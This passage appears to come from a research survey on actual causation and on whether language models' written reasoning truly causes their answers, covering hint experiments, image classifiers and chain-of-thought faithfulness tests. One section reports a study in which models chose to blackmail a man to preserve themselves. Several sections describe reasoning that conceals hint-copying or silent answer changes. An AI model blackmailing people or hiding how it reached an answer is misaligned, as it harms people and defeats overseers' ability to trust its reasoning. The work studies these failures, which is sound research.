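Under the earlier versions, the variables in W can take values they did not actually have. In circuit 1, we can suppose that the content did not yield B. H then determines whether the answer is B, so H is a cause by itself under the 2005 version, and so is K. Halpern sees merit in both treatments. Calling each factor a cause is natural, but the 2015 version distinguishes this case from one where Y = (H and K). In that case, each factor is a but-for cause, and all three versions count it as a cause by itself.

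If W could take any imagined values, Billy's throw would count as a cause too, since it matters when Suzy doesn't throw. The 2001 version therefore adds a second test. With X at its actual value and W at its imagined values, the outcome must still occur, even if one resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because, if Suzy doesn't throw and one resets "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives although Billy throws.

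The restriction turned out to be too weak. Suppose A loads B's gun but B doesn't shoot, while C loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because one can imagine that B shot and C didn't. The 2005 version requires the outcome to occur even if only some of the variables in W take their imagined values. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is no longer a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, found that this change also allows some causes to consist of several variables, whereas causes under the 2001 version are always single variables.

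The 2005 version also gives odd results. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the two votes for B are not causes of A's victory. But if a third candidate runs and receives no votes, the votes for B become causes. This is because we can now imagine that eight of A's supporters had defected to the third candidate, in which case a similar defection by one of B's supporters would have produced a tie. The 2015 version avoids this result because it doesn't allow imagined defections.

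The versions also differ when causes have different strengths. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, the 2015 version makes the pair a cause, and the earlier versions make each company a cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the 2015 version. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause, but only if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. The same questions would arise for a model that adds up several pieces of evidence and gives a particular answer when the total exceeds some threshold.

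### Beckers's alternative

Beckers objects to how Halpern and Pearl revised their definition case by case to match intuitions about examples. He argues that there are too many examples and conflicting intuitions for that method to settle anything. He starts instead from an idea close to Mackie's, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. He combines six kinds of causal sufficiency with two readings of "necessary" to get twelve definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, at least for outcomes in which a single variable takes a single value. None of the twelve matches the 2001 or 2005 version.

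The definition he prefers relies on strong sufficiency, where the explanation also lists the variables that nobody may interfere with. Beckers later restated it in terms of explanations. The value x of a factor, rather than x′, is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- x is part of a sufficient explanation of the outcome, and everything in that explanation actually happened;
- no other such explanation gets by with only some of the same factors and protected variables;
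- replacing x with x′ would not give an explanation that is at least as economical.

He illustrates the last condition with an office fire. A short circuit starts a fire, which sets off sprinklers that put it out, so the building doesn't burn down. The fire is sufficient for the building's survival as long as nobody interferes with the sprinklers, but the absence of a fire would have been sufficient regardless of the sprinklers. "No fire" can therefore replace "fire" in the explanation, so the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival. It is not a cause under Halpern's 2015 version either, because removing the fire never makes the building burn down. The example mainly shows why being part of a sufficient explanation is not enough to make something a cause.

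In circuit 1, the hint is sufficient for B as long as nobody interferes with F, but the absence of a hint is not. H is therefore a cause by itself under Beckers's definition, and so is K. In circuits 2 and 3, his definition gives the same results as Halpern's.

| Circuit | But-for test on single inputs | Halpern, 2015 | Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | H and K together | H, and also K | H, and also K |
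| 2 | Neither | H | H | H |
| 3 | Neither | K | K | K |

The disagreement over circuit 1 is small, since Halpern later suggested treating any part of a cause as a cause. But that suggestion creates a problem in another example. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first person disagrees with them, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go.

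If the first person had voted to stay, the majority would have decided the outcome and everyone would have stayed, so the first vote is a but-for cause. If only the second person had switched, the last four would have agreed and the first person's vote would still have won. But if the second person and one of the three opponents had both switched, the last four would not have agreed, and the majority would have voted to stay. Each opposing vote is therefore part of a cause of the outcome it opposed. Halpern and Beckers agree that only the first two votes should count as causes. Beckers's definition gives that result directly, while Halpern gets it by adding variables that record which rule decided the vote.

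Beckers takes another objection from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders the members to join him in shooting somebody. They always obey, and any one of the shots would have killed the victim. Under the 2015 version, only the leader is a cause. If he had acted differently, nobody would have shot, so he is a but-for cause, and AC3 prevents the other members from being even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable.

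Suppose software inserts a hint at B into the prompt whenever a question's content yields B, so that the hint H always equals the content K. In a model with only H, K and the answer Y, the content is a but-for cause and the hint isn't even part of a cause, although the network processes the hint exactly as before. This is a reason to leave the software out of the causal model when the question is how the network reached its answer. If the software is left in, adding G to the model would also make the hint part of a cause again, since H and G then form a minimal pair.

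Beckers's definition also has a drawback, which he acknowledges with an example. A factor in it counts as a cause even though changing it never changes the outcome, whatever else one changes or holds fixed. The factor only affects which of several routes leads to that outcome. Beckers finds it plausible to call the factor a cause and also plausible not to. The choice matters for self-explanations because a user who was told that such a factor caused the output could never confirm this by watching the output change, whereas under any of Halpern's versions some intervention must make a difference.

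### The choice of variables

If the causal model contains only H, K and Y, all three circuits have the equation Y = H or K, so they all get the same verdict as circuit 1. H is a cause by itself in circuit 2 only because the model includes G, whose actual value can serve as a witness. Halpern regards this dependence on the choice of variables as an advantage. He argues that including a variable for the mechanism suggests that the mechanism matters to whoever built the model.

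Whoever chooses the variables also has some power over the verdict. Halpern considers a forest fire for which lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough. If we add a variable for "there was a match but no lightning" and let the fire depend on either that variable or the lightning, only the lightning is a cause. There may be no fact that settles which variables to use in a story about a forest. But a claim that a neural network contains F and G can be wrong, although checking it takes more than the input-output table.

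Adding variables can also produce a verdict that people reject. Suppose an engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have done anyway. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if the model has one variable for which track the train takes, but it becomes a cause if the model has separate variables for "the train went left" and "the train went right". With separate variables, we can hold fixed that the train did not go left while supposing that the engineer did not flip the switch, and then the train takes neither track and never arrives.

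Beckers gives an example that has the same equations but draws the opposite reaction. A company hires a candidate only if neither of two people rejects the application. One rejects everybody who is religious, and the other rejects everybody who isn't. The company would have turned down a religious candidate even if they hadn't been religious, so the decision doesn't depend on religion by the but-for test. But Beckers concludes that the candidate's religion caused the rejection and that the process was unfair. Religion is also a cause under Halpern's 2015 version, because the company hires the candidate if one makes them non-religious while holding fixed that the second person did not reject the application.

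Circuit 2 also has this structure if we assume that the content yields B. The hint sends the model down one route to B, and without it the model would have taken the other. Structural equations alone can't explain why people accept religion as a cause of the rejection but don't accept the switch as a cause of the arrival. In 2008 Halpern therefore added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A witness then counts only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. A train that doesn't go left when the switch points left is abnormal, so the switch no longer counts as a cause.

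One could make the same complaint about circuit 2, where the witness requires a hint-first model not to calculate even though it has no hint. The cases seem to differ in whether anyone cares about the route. A passenger cares only that the train arrives, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model copied its answer cares how the model reached it, so the verdict that the hint caused the answer is the useful one for the auditor.

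### Images with independent pixels

Most methods that compute actual causes for neural networks include only the inputs and the output in the causal model. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), treat an image classifier this way. Each pixel is a variable, the label is another, and they assume that no pixel affects any other. They call a set of pixels an explanation of a label, relative to a chosen range of images, if it meets these conditions:

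- giving those pixels their stated values produces the label for every image in the range;
- whenever an image in the range has those values and that label, at least one of the pixels is part of an actual cause of the label;
- no smaller set of pixels meets the first two conditions.

A weaker version requires only that the first two conditions hold with high probability. An image can have several explanations. For example, a classifier might label a picture "cat" because of the ears and nose, but the tail and hind paws might also have been enough.

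If the pixels are independent, witnesses make no difference, because a pixel held at its actual value would have kept that value anyway. The but-for test, applied to sets of pixels, therefore finds all the actual causes. Similarly, Beckers proves that under his own definition, every part of a minimal sufficient explanation is an actual cause when no input affects another. If the model contains only independent inputs and an output, actual causation adds nothing to the tests of necessity and sufficiency, provided that those tests cover sets of factors as well as single ones.

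Chockler and Halpern say that it is generally unrealistic to assume pixels are independent, since pixels showing a cat's ear usually sit above pixels showing an eye. They adapt the bottle example to two linked pixels, where turning on the first keeps the second off. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. Switching off the first pixel turns on the second, so the label stays the same and the first pixel fails the but-for test even though it caused the label. Chockler and Halpern know of no existing tool that accounts for such links.

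The quality of an explanation also depends on the range of images considered. Tumours are rare, so for a scan labelled "no tumour", a single pixel could score highly on the probabilistic conditions. Most scans containing that pixel value have no tumour, and changing the pixel along with certain others would produce a scan that shows one. To avoid such useless explanations, Chockler and Halpern recommend using scans from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1.

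An exact search over all sets of pixels is infeasible for ordinary images. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) present ReX, a tool that approximates the explanations using only black-box queries. In their comparison, ReX was the most efficient black-box tool and found the smallest explanations. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) also use only queries to divide an image into its sufficient and necessary parts. This takes about six seconds per image for ResNet50, a widely used classifier.

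### Inputs that affect one another

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, drop the assumption that inputs are independent. Their main example is a network that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. It has five yes-or-no inputs: high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. In their causal model, income affects expenses, income and expenses affect cash flow, and cash flow and the guarantor affect exposure. Each feature also depends on a background factor.

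One applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network gives a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats anything from 0.5 upwards as high risk. To find the causes under Halpern's 2015 version, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of features, starting with single ones, and reverse their values.
2. For each remaining feature, either hold it at its actual value or let it follow its equation.
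3. Run the network on the resulting inputs. If the score falls below 0.5 for some choice in step 2, the set is a cause, and the features held fixed are its witness.
4. Move on to larger sets, skipping any that contain a cause already found.

Trying every choice in step 2 would take too long with many features, so the algorithm leaves some choices open and calculates the lowest and highest scores they could lead to. If the lowest is at least 0.5, it discards all those choices at once. If the highest is below 0.5, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it settles one more choice and calculates again.

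| Feature reversed | Effect on the score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Stays at 0.5 or more, whichever other features one holds fixed | Not a cause |
| High expenses | Falls to 0.41 | Cause |
| Unsecured exposure | Stays at 0.5 or more | Not a cause |
| Guarantor | Stays at 0.5 or more | Not a cause |
| Negative cash flow | Falls below 0.5, but only if exposure stays at its actual value | Cause, with exposure as the witness |

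Cash flow counts as a cause only because of the witness. The but-for test would miss it because, given this applicant's background factors, removing the negative cash flow would create unsecured exposure, which would keep the risk high. No larger set is a cause, so the applicant has two separate causes, each consisting of one feature.

In tests on artificial causal models with trained networks, 68.7% of the algorithm's 115 completed runs had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. A self-explanation that names one cause may therefore be true and still leave out others.

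Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects households in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, for reviews of benefit errors. They based their causal model on the programme's regulations. When the model included dependencies between inputs, the median number of causes per household was 23. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model.

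These dependencies concern households and applicants, and the causal model leaves out the network's inner workings. The algorithm uses the weights to calculate the intervals, but treats the network as a fixed function from inputs to a score. It would find only the pair of H and K for each of the three circuits.

What counts as "spurious" also depends on whether the inputs are treated as independent. For another applicant, Strobel and colleagues find that the lack of a high income is a cause by itself, because a change in income would also change other features. If the inputs are independent, no single feature is a cause, but three pairs of features are. Editing only the income on the form would not change the network's decision. The independent version is the right one for judging a self-explanation, because faithfulness concerns the network and not the applicant's finances.

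### Degrees of causation

Halpern's definition needs only one witness, however far-fetched, and gives a yes-or-no answer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces that answer with a score. Its example is a bank that checks the credit of male loan applicants only and rejects everyone else without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. By the but-for test, therefore, neither her gender nor her credit was a cause.

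Under Halpern's definition, her gender is the cause, and the witness is the fact that she did not fail a credit check. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, SHAP tends to divide responsibility about equally between gender and credit. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency also assign her credit about as much responsibility as her gender, because they do not use a witness to hold the unused credit check fixed.

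Their method measures how often changing a factor would alter the outcome, averaged over many choices of which variables to hold fixed and which alternative values to try. It combines this with a similar measure of sufficiency. In circuit 2, there are eight ways to choose which of K, F and G to hold at their actual values. Setting H to 0 changes the answer in two of them, those that hold G but not F. If all eight were weighted equally, the necessity part would be a quarter for H alone and 0 for K.

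Sampling can estimate such an average without trying every combination. Under conditions that Urbaniak and colleagues state, a factor's score is above zero exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. But if only a few rare witnesses reveal a cause, sampling may miss them, or the other combinations may make the score negligible. The analyst also chooses the weights, and can use them to discount freak circumstances. If someone drops a match that sets fire to a squirrel's tail, and the squirrel runs to a petrol station and starts a fire there, a low weight for those circumstances reduces the person's score. The method also needs a trained causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, so the analyst still has to find the right variables and equations.

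### The cost of an exact search

Halpern proves that deciding whether the value of a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete under his 2015 version. A proposed witness is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a set of variables the problem is D₁ᴾ-complete, because it also requires showing that no smaller set would work. The 2001 and 2005 versions are harder still, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Even checking a proposed witness can require a search under those versions, because the outcome has to persist under many combinations of resets.

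In an exhaustive search, each variable can be part of the candidate cause, stay at its actual value or follow its equation. With n variables, that gives up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 23 trillion for 28 variables. Trying every combination stopped being feasible after 20 variables. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm completed all its runs with 28 variables within the limit of three minutes each, but failed on all its runs with 34. When it looked only for causes of up to eight variables, it still solved some cases with 56.

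In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that works backwards from the outcomes that did not occur to find which combinations of earlier values would have led to them. It then checks whether any of these combinations matches the actual situation, apart from the candidate cause. The method finds every actual cause and isn't limited to yes-or-no variables, but the researchers tested it with only up to 15 variables.

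Language models compute far more activations than this for every token, so an exact search can't treat each activation as a variable. The search is easy with a few high-level variables such as H, K, F and G, because there are at most 81 combinations to check.

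## Written reasoning as a cause of the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read and change this text without examining the network's internals. The prompt affects the text, and the text affects the answer. Statisticians call a variable in this position a mediator. The prompt can also affect the answer directly, because the model can still use it when answering.

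A transformer computes each token from the tokens before it, so it processes pasted text just as it would process the same words if it had written them. Replacing the written reasoning therefore intervenes on the mediator.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose the model in the constructed example now samples its output and writes its reasoning before answering, and an auditor tests it on hard questions. Its reasoning texts argue for B 20% of the time without the hint and 70% of the time with it. The table shows how often the model then answers B.

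| | Text argues for another answer | Text argues for B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 10% | 90% |
| Hint | 40% | 90% |

The hint's total effect on the answer includes any effect it has by changing the text. The model answers B in 26% of cases without the hint (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%) and in 75% with it (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 90%), so the total effect is 49 percentage points.

The natural direct effect is the change from adding the hint while keeping the texts the model would have written without it. The auditor can measure this by pasting texts from unhinted runs into hinted prompts. The model then answers B in 50% of cases, so the direct effect is 24 points. The natural indirect effect is the change from keeping the hint but replacing those texts with the ones the model writes when it sees the hint. This raises the share of B answers from 50% to 75%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. *A First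 Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the same definitions, under which the two effects add up to the total.

A controlled direct effect is instead measured with the text fixed at one chosen version. In this example, the effect is 30 points if the text argues for another answer and 0 if it argues for B.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured the direct and indirect effects for ChatGPT and GPT-4. They changed questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" by replacing Vulcan with Neptune, and obtained reasoning for each version. They measured the direct effect by combining the new question with the old reasoning, and the indirect effect by combining the old question with the new reasoning. On school maths problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 points when they swapped the reasoning and by 1 point when they swapped the question. GPT-4's accuracy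 fell by 21 and 30 points respectively, so it relied less on the reasoning and more on the question than ChatGPT did.

These two figures need not add up to the total effect, because both are measured from the original question and text. In the constructed example, removing the hint but keeping the hinted texts would lower the rate of B by 9 points, and swapping only the texts would lower it by 25, but the total effect is 49.

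### Needed, enough, or on the path

Averages over many runs don't show what happened in any one of them. A claim about a single run could be that the written reasoning was necessary for the answer, that it was sufficient to produce the answer, or that the model actually reached the answer through it rather than by another route.

Suppose the prompt contains both the hint and the figures, and the model settles on B as soon as it reads the hint. It then writes a correct calculation that ends in B. If an experimenter deletes the calculation, the model still answers B, so the calculation was not necessary. If the experimenter pastes the calculation into a prompt without the hint or the figures, the model again answers B, so the calculation is sufficient. But it did not cause the answer in the original run, and a user who reads it will wrongly conclude that the model got B from the figures.

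Another model might take its answer from the end of its text and use the hint only if there is no text. Both tests would give the same results for this model as for the previous one, although its answer came through the text. This is preemption again, with the hint and the text as the competing causes. The experimenter can tell the two models apart by replacing the calculation with one that ends in C. The model that settled on B early still answers B, and the one that follows its text answers C.

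Real models sometimes follow written reasoning they don't need. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model from different stages of training, which solved 99% and 98% of a set of problems without written reasoning. For each of ten problems that both versions had solved this way, the experimenters gave the earlier version a complete piece of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. It gave that wrong answer all ten times.

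*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished text mainly picks up the answer stated in it, for instance in a closing line, and makes less use of the steps. If so, the model's answer can depend on the text without depending on the reasoning in it. An experimenter who changes the steps and the stated answer together can't tell which of them affected the model's answer.

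Written reasoning can also be a true explanation of an answer it didn't cause. If the network works out B from the figures before writing anything and then writes down the same calculation, the text is accurate, even though deleting it wouldn't change the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested reasoning texts as well as ordinary explanations and found that both helped other models predict behaviour, which a text can do whether or not it caused the answer.

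### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Most of the current tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and changed its reasoning in four ways:

- They cut the text short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer is already the final one, the rest of the text was not needed.
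- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, the model may be ignoring the text.
- They paraphrased the start of the text and let the model continue, to check whether the exact wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the whole text with dots, to check whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens to compute with.

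One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

The table gives results for four of the eight sets. A reliance score of 0 would mean that the change never affected the answer, and scores closer to 1 mean that the answer changed more often.

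| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance, text cut short | Reliance, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the science questions. On logic, the model relied on its reasoning even though the reasoning barely improved its accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on what it writes. Dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less, probably because they could answer more of the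 questions without it.

It is hard to get models to answer without written reasoning, which the comparison requires. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open-weight models answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested gained 2.7 points from written reasoning compared with answers it gave when asked to show no working, but 16.0 points compared with answers they forced it to give immediately.

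Deleting text can also exaggerate its importance, because a model may react to the unusual format. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model should intervene or hold back, cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Compared with the filler, the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so its content had a modest effect. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses another control, a placebo edit that changes the wording of a task but not its meaning.

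### When the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence from 2026 on whether reasoning models depend on their written reasoning, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer.

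The model's confidence in its answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the jump, the model often had some confidence in one or more other answers, which it then dropped. Afterwards the answer stayed the same, even though the rest of the text often included doubts about it or rechecks of it. The jump came 43–68% of the way through the text for gpt-oss-20b, but often only 13–23% of the way through for Gemma.

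The researchers then shifted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths by between 1 and 5.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the jump | Answer survives changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. This seems too strong, since changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases (second row). The comparison is also biased towards their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact earlier part when they changed the later numbers, but they removed everything after the earlier numbers when they changed those.

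When a model rechecks its work and finds no error, its answer stays the same, but the check might have changed the answer if there had been an error. The model's statement "I checked the result" can therefore be true even though the check made no difference to the answer.

The study excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so it can't show how often the whole reasoning text has no effect on the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) included easier questions in *Reasoning Theater*. They found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on answers to simple recall questions early and kept writing, while on hard science questions, the answer they favored really changed as they wrote. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and up to 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of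 model mattered more than the difficulty of the task.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) finds that reasoning steps with a real effect on the answer are often interleaved with steps that have hardly any, so the idle steps may not all come at the end.

### Starting the model on a flawed argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested how models respond when another model has written the start of their reasoning. They collected 7,186 problems in seven areas, including coding, maths and legal decisions. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They scored only cases where the argument contradicted the model's original conclusion.

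A model passes if it meets three conditions:

- its original reasoning and answer are consistent;
- its output after the insertion is also consistent, which allows a change of position only if the model identifies what was wrong;
- the insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

The 12 open-weight models failed in 49.7% of cases. Pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Across tasks, they ranged from 24% on coding to 70% on legal decisions, with maths at 28%. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. In a silent correction, for example, the text supports one answer but the model gives another, and the explanation omits whatever caused the change.

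Two families of models with 7 billion parameters had pass rates of 60% and 61% after supervised training on worked examples. Adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct final answers, lowered these rates to 46% and 51%.

Under the third condition, a model fails if it openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither conclusion has changed, but passes if it accepts the flawed argument and gives the wrong answer. RFEval therefore measures whether an argument the model did not write can steer it and whether the model's text is consistent with its answer. The failure rate does not estimate how often models' own reasoning is false.

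### Scoring single steps

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply PNS, Pearl's probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, to individual steps. Let S be the original reasoning, y the correct answer, and S′ a version in which an alternative replaces one step and a model rewrites everything after it. A_S is the answer the model gives after reading S. Then

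PNS = P(A_S = y and A_S′ ≠ y)

This normally requires a noise coupling, because it concerns two runs at once. But if the original reasoning always gives y, the first condition always holds, and the formula reduces to

PNS = 1 − P(A_S′ = y)

The procedure first checks that the full text gives the correct answer. It then goes through the steps in order and has a model judge several rewritten versions of each. A step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of rewritten versions that fail to reach the correct answer, so if 3 out of 10 still reach it, the PNS is 0.7. The procedure drops any step whose PNS is below a threshold.

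With Qwen-2.5-72B, the procedure cut the average text on school maths problems from 114 tokens to 27, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On hard competition problems, the text barely shrank, from 531 tokens to 523. The procedure uses the correct answers, so the gains in accuracy on these same problems are hard to interpret. Training a small DeepSeek model on 1,229 shortened texts reduced its reasoning on another set of maths problems from 77 steps to 33, while accuracy rose from 76% to 78%.

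These scores show which steps help a model reach the correct answer, but a test of self-explanation needs to show which steps led to the answer the model gave, even if it was wrong. The judge also assesses whether the rewritten reasoning is coherent, so a low score can reflect the quality of the argument as well as its effect.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports necessity and sufficiency separately for 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, which may partly reflect redundant steps. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks, and hardly any single step was enough to recover the answer. OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's raw reasoning, so these figures presumably describe steps in the visible reply.

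### Texts the model would not have written

Edited text may be text that the model would never have produced, which raises the same problem as unnatural prompts. The model may also correct an inserted error and give the same answer. The text then appears to have no effect on the answer, even if the model relied on it in the original run. Error correction is a backup cause here, like the second rock-thrower.

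In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters and Wikipedia passages into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. They used only problems that the models could solve, and the models nearly always recovered. After a passage about American history appeared in a maths problem, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War". The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after five wrong steps in a row.

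Paraphrasing did more damage than most of these disruptions. About 15% of the sentences in the models' reasoning normally express doubt, but only about 7% did in the paraphrased texts. The models continued in the same confident style, often wrote much less and made more mistakes. A paraphrase that keeps the content can therefore still remove something that affects the answer.

A model can correct an error in its reasoning without recognising that somebody has tampered with the text. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four large open-weight models whether anyone had altered their reasoning. Even after a warning, the models were usually only slightly better than chance, and they often failed to notice that the second half of the reasoning was missing. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than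 to another model's. This makes it less likely that models recognise these tests and adjust their answers, but it doesn't make the edited texts natural.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid inserting text the model didn't write by having it generate the alternatives. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, have the model continue from there 100 times, and select the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then compare the resulting answers with those the model gives when the original sentence stays. If the original sentence's idea returns later in a continuation, they cut and resample again until it no longer appears.

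Researchers applied resampling to an invented scenario in which models can blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to reveal his affair. Some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the models planned the threat had a larger effect. The models therefore did not need to write down the motive to choose blackmail, although the same motive could have influenced them without appearing in the text.

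The effect of inserting new text into a model's reasoning depends heavily on the text's source. When Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting handwritten sentences or sentences from other runs, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they instead selected sentences with the same meaning from the model's own continuations, the rate fell much further, in some cases to zero. Earlier studies that inserted foreign text may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on their reasoning.

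Resampling can also measure an indirect effect. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose reasoning that the model had written with the hint present but that didn't mention it, and pasted growing portions of this reasoning into the same question without the hint. As the portions grew, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had therefore affected the answer by influencing many small choices in the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned it.

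Resampling has limits too. It compares a sentence only with alternatives the model tends to write, so it may miss a rare one that would change the answer. It reveals little when the model gives the same answer every time. Each continuation uses new random draws, so the result is an average effect, not a counterfactual about the original run.

### What outside users can test

All these tests require the raw text, and most also require a way to replace it with an altered version. Anyone with enough computing power can read and alter the text with an open-weight model. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that is black-box in the sense that it ignores activations, but even this method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its output after changes to the reasoning.

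The leading commercial models don't allow this. Anthropic says that users see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and that many of its models return no summary by default. OpenAI also offers summaries, along with an encrypted version of the reasoning that users can pass back in later turns but can't read. Some customers may be able to get the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, since AWS's *Extended thinking* says users who want it should contact their account team.

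Napa and colleagues had to leave out proprietary frontier models because their interfaces don't let users supply the start of the reasoning. Han and colleagues note that some providers verify a signature on the reasoning, which makes direct editing difficult, so Han and colleagues tried putting the flawed argument into the conversation instead. The models often treated it as something the user had said.

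Users can't always remove the reasoning either. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, with reasoning always on, so an outsider can't compare the models' answers with and without it.

Users who can't see a model's raw reasoning can still change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and measure the total effect on the answer, but they can't measure how much of that effect went through the reasoning. They can also ask for a step-by-step explanation in the visible reply, edit it and send it back, but the model may have reached its answer in the hidden reasoning before writing the first visible step. A summary of the hidden reasoning is another explanation whose faithfulness needs checking, and editing it doesn't change the reasoning it describes.

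## What can be identified from queries alone

Suppose an auditor can send a model any prompt as often as they like, but sees only its answers. If the model is deterministic, the auditor could in principle record its answer to every prompt. This table determines whether any claim about how the output depends on the input is true, including claims that an edit would flip the answer or that a hint is sufficient over a stated range of prompts. It also determines which parts of the prompt are actual causes, provided the causal model contains only those parts and the answer. All these claims are identified, because two models with the same table can't differ on any of them.

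### Definitions that merge

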